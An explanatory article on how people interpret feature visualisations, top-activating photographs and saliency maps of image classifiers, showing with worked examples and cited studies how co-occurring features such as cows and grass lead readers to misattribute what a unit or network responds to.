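# How people interpret feature visualisations and saliency maps when image features occur together

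## What do these pictures show, and what is a spurious correlation?

Researchers use feature visualisations and saliency maps to find out how an image-recognition network reaches its output. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to produce a strong response in one part of the network. A saliency map, sometimes called an attribution map, is a heatmap over a photograph that scores each region by its importance to the output. Researchers often set both beside ordinary photographs that produce a strong response. A person then has to interpret these pictures and describe what the network responds to. They can get this wrong when things often appear together in photographs, as cows and grass do.

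### Units and their activations

Most of these networks are classifiers, which take a photograph as a grid of numbers (the red, green and blue values of each pixel) and return a score for every label on a fixed list. Much of the research concerns InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an older classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted under 1,000 labels.

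The network computes the scores from the pixels in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A neuron produces one of these numbers for one position in the image. In a convolutional network (CNN) like InceptionV1, the same small computation runs at every position, and the neurons that share it form a channel. "Unit" here means one neuron or one channel, and its activation is the size of its response to an image or part of one. A channel has one value per position, so researchers need a way to summarise those values. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used synthetic images optimised for a channel's average activation over all positions.

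A feature is the visual property that a unit or a direction responds to. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If a unit's activation is 0 on a street scene and 9 on a portrait of a collie, something in the portrait caused the difference. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation, and a later unit that responds to dog heads in any pose. They speculate that networks consist of understandable features like these, and acknowledge that many researchers doubt it.

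### Three kinds of picture

To find the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, a researcher runs every photograph in a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and keeps the few with the highest activations. Borowski and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet's validation set and showed participants either one or nine at a time. These photographs do not show which part of the image caused the activation, and the selection is limited to what the dataset contains.

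Feature visualisation replaces the search through a dataset with a search through possible images:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is a candidate image, and a(x) is the unit's activation on it. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what the researcher will accept, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means that x* is the image for which the quantity in brackets is largest. Suppose one candidate has an activation of 10 and a penalty of 4, and another has an activation of 9 and a penalty of 1. With λ = 1, the second candidate wins by 8 to 6. With λ = 0.1, the first wins by 9.6 to 8.9. The choice of penalty therefore affects the picture the reader sees.

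In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used this form of the objective for whole labels, with a(x) as the score for a label such as "goose" and R(x) as the sum of the squared pixel values. They took the idea from work that Erhan and colleagues published in 2009.

Trying every possible image is impossible, so the program starts from random noise or a blank image and changes it in small steps. At each step it calculates, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the quantity in brackets, and adjusts the pixel in that direction. Unlike training, this process changes the image and not the network. After many steps, the search settles on an image that no small change would improve, though it may not be the best possible image.

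Without the penalty, the search tends to end in fine-grained noise, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization*. According to an essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, researchers have kept the adjustments that made the results easier for people to understand. A feature visualisation therefore shows what image would activate the unit most strongly under a penalty that people chose partly for legibility.

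A saliency map is meant to show which regions of a particular photograph mattered to a particular output. There are several ways to compute one.

The gradient method, also from Simonyan and colleagues, measures how fast the label's score would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weight on each pixel would measure its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves approximately like one for very small changes to a given image, and the gradient supplies the weights. For each pixel, the map shows the largest gradient size among the three colour channels, ignoring the sign. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot, but the pixel's present value may not have raised the score.

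Grad-CAM works at the network's last convolutional layer, where the channels tend to respond to whole parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate a weight for each channel by averaging the gradient of the label's score over all positions in that channel. They multiply each channel's grid of activations by its weight, add up the grids and set negative totals to zero, so only evidence for the label remains. The heatmap is coarse. For VGG, a classifier of the period, it has 14 by 14 cells stretched over the whole photograph. But it separates the labels better than a method that traces gradients back to the pixels. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's map covers the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for "dog", while the pixel method gave almost the same picture for both.

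Random masking needs no access to the network's internals. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random combinations of regions in an image, runs each masked copy through the network and records the score. A pixel's value in the resulting map estimates the average score over all the maskings that leave that pixel visible. The method builds on *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which covered portions of an image to find out which ones the classification depended on. In one RISE example, a classifier found a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep were scarce in the training data, which is plausible, though the map alone cannot establish it.

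People typically take that last step when they use saliency maps. The map shows a location, and the reader infers which property matters there. If a patch on an animal's flank is bright, the network could be responding to "cow", "brown" or "short fur". The location may also be wrong, so researchers test saliency maps on networks where they know the answer in advance.

Researchers still use all three kinds of picture, often together. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied six vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into square patches. For each feature, they showed participants one synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and a RISE heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps scored regions by their effect on a feature inside the network, since the same methods work for internal activations as well as labels.

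### Why one unit can respond to several things

Many units respond to more than one feature, and researchers call these units polysemantic. For example, unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something that these might share, such as a common shape, and concluded that there was nothing, because the feature visualisations contain distinct whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

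The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such a network cannot give every feature its own neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how superposition might work by training very small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

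This packing causes interference, because the directions overlap and one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If features are seldom active at the same time, the interference is rare enough for the packing to be worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to unpack the mixture. It is a small additional network that learns to re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of many. It has two halves, which Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write as follows:

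z = σ(W_enc(e − b_pre) + b_enc)

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

The list e contains the activations for one image patch. The encoder turns e into a much longer list z, whose entries are the new features, and the decoder uses z to produce ê, a reconstruction of e. The W's are tables of learned weights, the b's are learned offsets, and σ is a function that helps keep most entries of z at zero. Training makes ê as close to e as possible while allowing only a few entries of z to be active. In Colin and colleagues' study, the autoencoders for five of the six models had 7,680 features each, and at most 38 could be active on any patch.

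There is evidence that sparse autoencoders find features that are hard to see in single units. The curve-responding units of InceptionV1 had gaps in the orientations they covered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find additional curve features that filled some of these gaps. Whether each feature generally stands for one concept is less settled. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the standard measures of how interpretable such features are, and found that the measures did not correlate with one another or with a score that they had checked in a user study.

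Even if an autoencoder worked perfectly, readers could still misinterpret its features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) observes that explanations drawn from a feature's most activating images rest on correlated visual evidence. Suppose a feature responds only to grass. If the grassiest photographs in the dataset are of pasture, many of the photographs that activate the feature most strongly will also show cows.

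### Co-occurrence, spurious cues and learned shortcuts

Two things co-occur when they appear in the same images more often than expected by chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs contain a cow and 300 contain grass. If the two were unrelated, about 30 photographs would contain both. If 90 contain both, cows and grass co-occur.

In that collection, grass also predicts the label "cow". A cow appears in 90 of the 300 photographs with grass (30 per cent), but in only 10 of the 700 without it (about 1.4 per cent). Yet grass is not part of what "cow" means, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. Grass is therefore a spurious cue, an image property that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to what the label means. The statistical relation between such a cue and the label is called a spurious correlation. The correlation is real in the data, but it is spurious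 because it can vanish when the photographs come from somewhere else.

A spurious cue is a property of the data, and a network trained on that data may or may not come to depend on it. If it does, the dependence is called a learned shortcut. The cow example comes largely from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who ran photographs of cows through a commercial labelling service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal".

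In their main experiment, which used many more photographs, Beery and colleagues trained a classifier, Inception-v3, on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19 per cent of animal pictures from the locations where it had trained and 41 per cent from new locations, although the species were much the same. Dependence on familiar backgrounds would produce this pattern, but it is probably not the only cause. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, the error rate still rose from 8 per cent at familiar locations to nearly 20 per cent at new ones. Lighting and viewing angles also differ between cameras, and either could account for part of the rise.

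### The cow on grass: four combinations

Misattribution occurs when a reader mistakenly credits a network's activity to a feature that did not cause it. It differs from a learned shortcut, which is in the network, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cow on grass a high score for "cow", and a reader studies the feature visualisations and saliency maps and decides what produced the score.

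| | The reader believes it is the cow | The reader believes it is the grass |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses the cow | Correct | Misattribution: a false alarm |
| The network uses the grass | Misattribution: a missed shortcut | Correct: the reader has found a shortcut |

A reader who misses a shortcut approves a faulty network. Ordinary testing may well miss the fault too, because test photographs from the same source also show cows on grass. In use, the network then fails to detect a cow on a beach or detects one in an empty meadow. After a false alarm, the reader may reject a sound network, pay for new training photographs that it did not need, or create a fault by removing a unit labelled "grass" that also carried information about cows.

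People can miss a shortcut that a model uses, or report one that it doesn't use. Avoiding one error can make the other more likely, so a low rate of just one is weak evidence that someone reads the pictures well. Someone who answers "grass" every time will never miss a model's reliance on grass, but will also report it when the model doesn't rely on grass.

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, because a network can use the cow and the grass together, in any proportion. It is also not a defect for a single unit inside the network to respond to grass, since a classifier may need to recognise grass for other labels. The unit's response becomes part of a shortcut only if the score for "cow" depends on it. Either way, a reader who takes the unit for a cow detector has made a misattribution.

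An intervention can show which row of the table applies. This is a deliberate change to an image, such as covering or replacing a part, to see how the network's response changes. The original photograph is not enough because both networks give it a high score. When the cow is moved onto sand, the score should stay high if the network uses the cow and drop sharply if it uses the grass.

Researchers have to test people to find out how they interpret these pictures. A common test is the forced-choice task, in which participants pick one of a fixed set of answers, so the score expected from guessing is known. Borowski and colleagues showed participants two new photographs and asked which one strongly activated the unit, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Participants can choose correctly even if they are wrong about what the unit detects. For example, if the photographs show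 a cow on grass and a city street, a participant who mistakes a cow unit for a grass unit will still correctly pick the cow on grass.

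## Why can strongly activating photographs suggest the wrong feature?

Researchers usually show strongly activating photographs in a grid, and the reader looks for something they all share, assuming that whatever is present every time the activation is high probably caused it. This works when the photographs have only one thing in common. If they all contain a dog's face, the reader concludes that the unit responds to dogs' faces. But such photographs also tend to share eyes, snouts and fur, and perhaps a lawn, and the grid is about equally good evidence for each of these.

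*Feature Visualization* gives two possible readings for each of four units in one layer of InceptionV1: baseball or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. The strongly activating photographs suggest the first reading in each pair. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert favour the second because, they argue, optimised images separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies those causes.

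A reader can also overlook what the photographs share. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* contains an early version of the grid, with nine image patches for each channel. For one channel in the fifth layer, the patches seem to have little in common because their foreground objects differ. Zeiler and Fergus traced the activations back to the pixels by setting every other activation in the layer to zero and running the network's operations in reverse. The patterns they recovered came from the grass in the background. They had some reason to trust this method, since covering the region it highlighted in their test photographs sharply reduced the channel's activation.

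### An eye or a whole face?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) mention a unit that might respond either to a dog's eye or to the whole face. They note that natural photographs may not separate the two, because eyes usually appear in faces. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how little nine photographs can help distinguish them.

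Suppose 95 per cent of the photographs with an eye also show the face, and the rest are extreme close-ups. Of the photographs with a face, 90 per cent show an eye, and in the rest the dog is asleep or has hair over its eyes. Assume for now that the grid is a random sample of the photographs that contain whatever the unit responds to. All nine photographs in the grid show both an eye and a face.

| If the unit responds to | Chance that one photograph shows both | Chance that all nine show both | Chance that at least one of nine shows only the feature the unit responds to |
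|---|---|---|---|
| the eye | 0.95 | 0.95⁹ = 0.63 | 0.37 |
| the whole face | 0.90 | 0.90⁹ = 0.39 | 0.61 |

The grid is therefore 0.63 / 0.39 = 1.6 times as likely if the unit responds to the eye as it is if the unit responds to the face. This is weak evidence for the eye, but many readers would probably take nine dogs' faces as evidence for the face.

How much the grid should change a reader's mind depends on what they believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the reader starts at 4 to 1 in favour of the face, perhaps because a face seems a more natural thing for a network to detect. The nine photographs reduce the odds to 4 / 1.6, or about 2.5 to 1, so the reader's confidence in the face falls from 80 per cent to 71 per cent. If the unit responds to the eye, the reader still favours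 the wrong answer despite having weighed the evidence correctly. It would take 26 photographs showing both the face and the eye to bring the reader to even odds.

If a strongly activating photograph showed an eye without a face, the reader could rule out a unit that responds only to whole faces. But even if the unit responds to the eye, a grid of nine photographs has only a 37 per cent chance of including one like this. The reader would need 59 photographs for a 95 per cent chance.

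Real units are less clear-cut, because activation varies in degree and one unit can respond to several things. Even so, a reader can learn more from one odd photograph than from all the typical ones. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in InceptionV1 whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated a more varied set of optimised images, some had no eyes, and fur seemed a better description. One of the photographs that activate this unit shows a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The spoon is much easier to explain if the unit detects a furry texture than if it detects dogs' heads.

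### Showing only the highest activations

In a real grid, the researcher keeps only the photographs with the highest activations, which can make the ambiguity worse than in a random sample. Suppose the eye unit responds most strongly to large, sharp eyes that face the camera, and 99 per cent of photographs of such eyes also show the face. A grid of nine then has only about a 9 per cent chance of including an eye without a face.

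The way a researcher selects photographs can also help separate eyes from faces. If the researcher ranks photographs by a channel's average activation over all positions, close-ups in which an eye fills the frame might come first, and the grid could then show mostly eyes without faces. This effect depends on the unit and on how the researcher summarises its activations.

A grid of the highest activations also leaves out images that activate the unit moderately. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) showed why this matters in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*. They trained a small convolutional network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart in images of a white shape on a black background. They controlled the training data so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. For the network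 they examined most closely, about 60 per cent of the training images followed this pattern.

They then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, and nothing about them suggested that position mattered. A reader would reasonably have concluded that this output responds to large squares. The researchers also drew six images at random from those with scores near zero. Three showed other shapes, all on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. These images revealed the influence of position, since being on the left had apparently raised the scores of the other shapes and being elsewhere had lowered the scores of some squares.

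Six images would be weak evidence by themselves, but the network's internal activations also suggested that it had learned about position. When O'Mahony and colleagues compared these activations across 1,000 test images, they found that the activations were somewhat similar for images with shapes in the same position, whatever the shape. This pattern was absent in a network trained without the bias. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because networks trained with a weak bias like this one did slightly better than the network trained without it on test images where shape and position were unrelated.

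A likely explanation is that several things add to the score, and the strongest of them decides the order at the top of the ranking. A large square provides so much evidence for "square" that its position hardly matters, but when the evidence from shape is weak, a small contribution from position can change the outcome. If the same holds for photographs, a grid of the highest activations will tend to hide the weaker influences that a reader looking for a shortcut wants to find. The experiment used a tiny network and artificial images, so it is still unclear how often this happens in large classifiers.

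The highest activations are also weak evidence of how selective a unit is. Even when every photograph in the grid shows a building, the unit may respond almost as strongly to many photographs without one. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports a test in which researchers labelled units, then measured their responses to images with and without the labelled object. The unit labelled "building" was active for 81 per cent of the building images and 73 per cent of the others. Its average activation was 2.08 on the building images and 1.81 on the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The unit labelled "cross walk" was much more selective, active for 91 per cent of the crossing images and 29 per cent of the others. A grid showing only buildings or only crossings would not have revealed this difference.

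In principle, the photographs that activate a unit most strongly need not resemble the others it responds to, because the location of a function's maximum does not determine its values elsewhere. An appendix to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) explains that someone could deliberately build a network in which a unit's top photographs do not match what it usually responds to. Such a network would be the product of sabotage, so we can infer little about ordinary networks from it, but the possibility matters to an auditor inspecting a network that someone else supplied.

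### The choice of dataset

People usually photograph a dog's whole body or its head, so a general collection may contain very few eyes without faces. Showing more photographs from the same collection helps slowly. With the invented figures above, going from nine photographs to 36 raises the chance of including an eye without a face from 37 to 84 per cent. If the researcher instead used a veterinary collection in which only half of the photographs with an eye show the whole face, the chance would be 99.8 per cent with nine photographs.

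Researchers often take the photographs from the network's training data or from test data collected in the same way. This is sensible for learning what a unit does on familiar images. But the correlation that could have taught the network a shortcut will then also appear in the grid and prevent the reader from recognising the shortcut.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known parallel in text. The researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a dataset of online questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events, and those from novels suggested a third pattern. Across four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern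 in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. They also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in the model's internal space, which suggests that a clear pattern is poor evidence that a neuron stands for one concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to BERT placing sentences on the same topic close together in its internal space. If one sentence is at the extreme end of some direction, its neighbours will often be there too, so the sentences share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Image networks may group photographs similarly, but the experiment did not test this, so the figures for BERT should not be applied to them.

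### When the active patch does not contain the cause

Whole photographs contain a lot that could be irrelevant, so researchers often mark or crop the patch where the activation is highest. Cropping hides the surroundings from the reader, but the network may still have used them.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) used a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features to study ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network he had trained to recognise types of aircraft. For each feature, he collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations. One feature seemed to respond mainly to rear landing gear, though it was sometimes active near the engine. All 50 of its patches came from photographs of Boeing 737s, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the feature responds to landing gear in general or to something more specific to the 737.

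To test how much the surroundings mattered, Sharma blurred parts of the photographs for eight features and measured the change in activation at the original patch. Blurring the patch alone reduced activation by 0.31 on average, while blurring the three-by-three block of patches around it reduced activation by 1.58. Blurring a block of the same size elsewhere in the photograph changed activation by only 0.29, so the larger blurred area alone does not explain the result. Sharma chose the eight features because they were easy to interpret, and blurring can disturb a network in ways that have little to do with the missing detail. Still, much of what activated these features seems to have been next to the patch a reader would have examined.

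In a vision transformer, the cause can be much further away. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers, and a step called self-attention lets every patch receive information from every other. In simplified form, each layer does this:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here hᵢ is the list for patch i, and hᵢ′ is the updated list. The list vⱼ contains the information available from patch j, and the weight αᵢⱼ sets how much of it patch i receives. The network calculates the weights from the contents of the patches, and for each receiving patch they add up to 1. If patch i shows bare floor and its weight for a patch showing spilled pills is 0.7, most of the information added to the floor patch comes from the pill patch. After many layers, the list for the floor patch may contain more about the rest of the photograph than about the floor.

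A sparse autoencoder processes these lists one patch at a time, so it can find a feature that is active at the floor patch because of the pills. A reader who looks at where the activation is highest sees only the floor.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose a method called Causal Feature Explanation to look for the actual source of a feature's activation. They start with a photograph and a feature that is active at one of its patches. They then work backwards from that activation through the autoencoder and the transformer, dividing the credit at each step among the inputs that contributed. This gives every patch of the photograph a score for its contribution, and the scores form a saliency map for that feature. They call the high-scoring region the feature's effective receptive field.

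The researchers tested the method on CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision transformer trained to match images with captions. To check whether the high-scoring patches produced the activation, they used an insertion test, adding patches from the original photograph to a blank image one at a time while measuring the feature's activation. They compared the order given by the new method with one that began with the patches where the feature had been most active. If a ranking puts the patches that cause the activation first, the activation should return after only a few patches.

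The activation returned faster with the new method's ranking across the layers the researchers tested. The improvement was modest for features whose most active patches already contained the relevant object. The researchers also tried several ways of dividing the credit, and the best was designed for transformers and accounts for how attention passes information between patches.

The test intervenes on the image, so it provides stronger evidence than a map that merely looks plausible. But an image with a few patches on a blank background is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may process it unusually. The test also shows only that a patch helps restore the activation in combination with the patches already there. It doesn't show which property of the patch mattered.

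Han and colleagues describe a feature they call "Despair". In the photograph they show, it is most active at a patch of floor in the background, while the new method assigns the activation to a spill of pills. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. Someone who saw only the most active patch might label the feature "floor" or dismiss it as noise. Seeing the whole photograph might lead them to choose "pills" or "sad face", but either label would be incomplete if the feature requires both. The clearest test would be to compare the feature's activation in photographs with only the pills, only the face, and both.

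To estimate how common such features are, the researchers examined the first 100 features in each layer by hand. They counted a feature as non-local when the patches where it was most active did not match the patches the method identified as its source. Non-local features were rare before layer 9, and the few in those early layers were active only at the class token, an extra position that gathers information about the whole image and has no patch of its own. The proportion was highest at layer 22, near the end of the network, at about 14 per cent. Many of these features represented abstract or composite ideas, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

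For most of the features Han and colleagues examined, even in the late layers, the most active patch was in roughly the right place. The 14 per cent figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 100 features had been a random sample, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent. They were also the first 100 features of a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains its earliest features to work as a small set on their own. These tend to be broader than later features, so the proportion among later ones could be quite different. The researchers acknowledge that the judgements were subjective and say that an automatic criterion is still needed.

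## Do optimised images remove the correlations found in photographs?

*Feature Visualization* bases its case for optimisation on how the search builds an image. The search starts from noise and adds a face, lawn or cow only if doing so increases the activation or reduces the penalty. Suppose a unit responds to eyes and ignores the rest of the face. The search adds an eye because it raises the activation. A snout would leave the activation unchanged, so nothing pushes the search to add one, even if every eye in the training photographs came with a snout. The optimised image should therefore show only the eye.

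This only works if the unit really does ignore the snout and the penalty does not favour it. Both conditions can fail.

### Dumbbells with arms attached

*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog, presents images optimised for labels such as "banana" and "dumbbell". The dumbbell images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network's training images might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that optimised images could help people correct such faults in training.

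The arms probably came from the network. The post's constraint, that neighbouring pixels should be correlated as they are in photographs, contains no information about arms. Drawing an arm therefore probably raised the score for "dumbbell", which would mean that the network had learned the correlation between arms and dumbbells and the optimisation preserved it. This is useful to someone looking for a shortcut, but it limits the 2017 argument, because optimisation can remove only the correlations that the network has not learned.

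The image also does not show how much the arm matters. The search maximises the score, so it includes anything that raises it, even slightly. The table gives invented scores for four networks, and in each case no image scores higher than the dumbbell with an arm.

| | Dumbbell alone | Arm alone | Dumbbell with arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm adds a little | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| The arm does most of the work | 1 | 9 | 10 |
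| The network needs both | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The arm makes no difference | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The arm is almost irrelevant in the first network, nearly sufficient in the second and necessary in the third. In the fourth it is incidental, and would appear only because of something other than the score, such as the penalty or chance patterns in the starting noise. To tell these networks apart, a researcher would have to measure the score on photographs of dumbbells on a rack and of bare arms, which the post doesn't report.

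A more recent network provides better evidence that backgrounds in optimised images can reflect what was learned in training. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied directions inside ResNet50, another ImageNet classifier. For each of 148 objects, they trained a simple classifier to separate the network's activations on 50 photographs with the object from its activations on 50 without it, and used the classifier's weights as the direction for that object. They made a second set of directions by training on outlines of the objects, which reduces the background's role. They then optimised images for both sets. The images for the first set showed more water with boats, more road with cars and more grass or hay with horses than those for the second. Both sets of images were made with the same program and constraints, so the extra background must have come from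 the directions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained new directions using only photographs that the first classifier had wrongly labelled as containing the object. Although this training included no examples of the object, the new directions identified photographs containing it with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the originals. The researchers then subtracted the part of the original "car" direction that it shared with the new one, and roads and vegetation became much less prominent in the optimised image. The researchers judged this by eye and had chosen the directions themselves, so the result does not show that ResNet50's own scores for cars depend on roads.

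Optimised images can also fail to show a learned correlation. For "building", saliency maps often highlighted the upper corners of photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the model used these corners to check for sky, and report that the other kinds of picture did not easily reveal this.

### Why the search needs constraints

The fine-grained noise that appears without a penalty comes partly from the way many networks save computation. Suppose a layer processes three pixels at a time and moves along two pixels at each step, so it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixel 3 belongs to two of these groups, and pixel 2 to only one. The gradient at pixel 3 adds up contributions from both groups, so it tends to be larger. Over a whole image, this produces a checkerboard of large and small gradients, and the search changes some pixels much more than their neighbours.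 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think this is an important part of the explanation, but say they do not fully understand it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimises images for features of diffusion models, which are networks that generate images by removing noise in many steps. It describes the same drift towards noise and attributes it partly to the checkerboards that each block of layers adds.

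The noise activates the unit strongly, so in a sense the search has succeeded. Researchers reject the result because it is illegible and because such patterns don't seem to occur in photographs. The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that nobody has conclusively shown that they don't occur. If networks use very fine patterns in photographs, a method that suppresses those patterns hides part of what the unit responds to.

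Any penalty amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this explicit. The image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) also maximises

exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

because the exponential function always rises when its input rises. The second factor acts as a prior, a statement of how probable each image is before anyone considers the unit. An optimised image therefore combines the unit's preferences with those of the prior, and co-occurrence can return through the prior.

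### Which constraints bring co-occurrence back?

A smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Some programs get a similar effect by blurring the image at every step. Both methods rely on the assumption that real images change gradually from one pixel to the next, and both suppress edges along with the noise. But neither contains any information about which objects appear together. A face drawn around an eye would add edges and so increase the penalty.

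Random transformations favour patterns that still activate the unit after small movements. For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5 per cent before each step. This assumes that a real object still activates the unit after such changes, which again gives no reason to put a face around an eye. The program also used colour correlations measured in the training photographs, so the photographs still influenced the images, but only their colour.

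Another technique generates several images at once and rewards them for being different. It helped show that the "dog's head" unit mentioned earlier responds mostly to fur. However, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn that this reward can add unrelated details, such as eyes. Eyes in these images may therefore come from the reward, even if the unit doesn't respond to them.

Learned image generators reintroduce the correlations found in photographs most directly. These networks are trained on photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. Optimisation adjusts the numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate image looks roughly like a photograph. If eyes appear with faces in the training photographs, the generator may be almost unable to produce an eye by itself.

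The earlier figures for eyes and faces show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a prior learned from photographs gives a probability of 0.95 to an eye with a face and 0.05 to an eye alone. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, it is about 0.05 for the first image and 3.00 for the second. Suppose also that a unit responds only to the eye, so its activation is 10 on both images. With λ = 1, the eye with a face scores 9.95 and the eye alone scores 7.00. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 9.99 and 9.70. The eye with a face also scores higher for any smaller positive λ, because the activations are equal and only the penalties differ. With a smoothness penalty instead, the eye alone would score higher.

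*Feature Visualization* arranges visualisation methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to photographs from the dataset, and warns of "misleading correlations" towards the photographic end. A less realistic image can therefore be safer for telling whether the network is responding to an eye or to a whole face.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, looked for a way to produce legible images without a generator. Earlier remedies no longer worked on large modern networks. The images they optimised for a vision transformer's labels contained far more fine detail than photographs do, despite the transformations.

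Their method, MACO, uses the fact that any image is a sum of waves of different widths and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

φ* = argmax E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes and φ is the list of phases. F⁻¹ adds the waves together to make an image, and τ is a random crop with a little added noise. E is the average over many such crops. Fel and colleagues optimised the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

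The average magnitudes record how much coarse and fine detail photographs contain, but not where anything is or what is next to it, so they should not make MACO any more likely to put a face around an eye. However, the image must contain as much detail as a whole photograph even if the unit responds to something small, and the remaining detail has to go somewhere in the image. Fel and colleagues note that optimised images often contain repeated patterns or unimportant elements, and they fade out the regions that mattered least during the search. They also acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to show a spurious feature. For example, if a scanner left fine, regular stripes on medical images and a network relied on them, MACO could not strengthen the waves that make up the stripes.

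Making the images more legible also lowers activation. For one vision transformer, the average label score was about 5 with MACO's random crops and noise and about 12 without them. The image a reader sees is therefore not the one that the network scores most highly.

### Do synthetic images and photographs take the same path?

Even an optimised image with no unwanted background might mislead the reader if the network processes it differently from a photograph. There was already some reason to doubt optimised images. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs help people predict a unit's response better than synthetic images do, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial advantage for synthetic images in a different task.

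In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked inside the network. They optimised images for the labels of InceptionV1, where the correct answer is known because each output stands for one label. They then recorded the activations in every layer for a photograph of, say, a cat and for the optimised "cat" image, and measured how similarly the two images ranked the units in that layer. To put the result on a common scale, they compared it with two baselines:

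similarity = (S_synthetic − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

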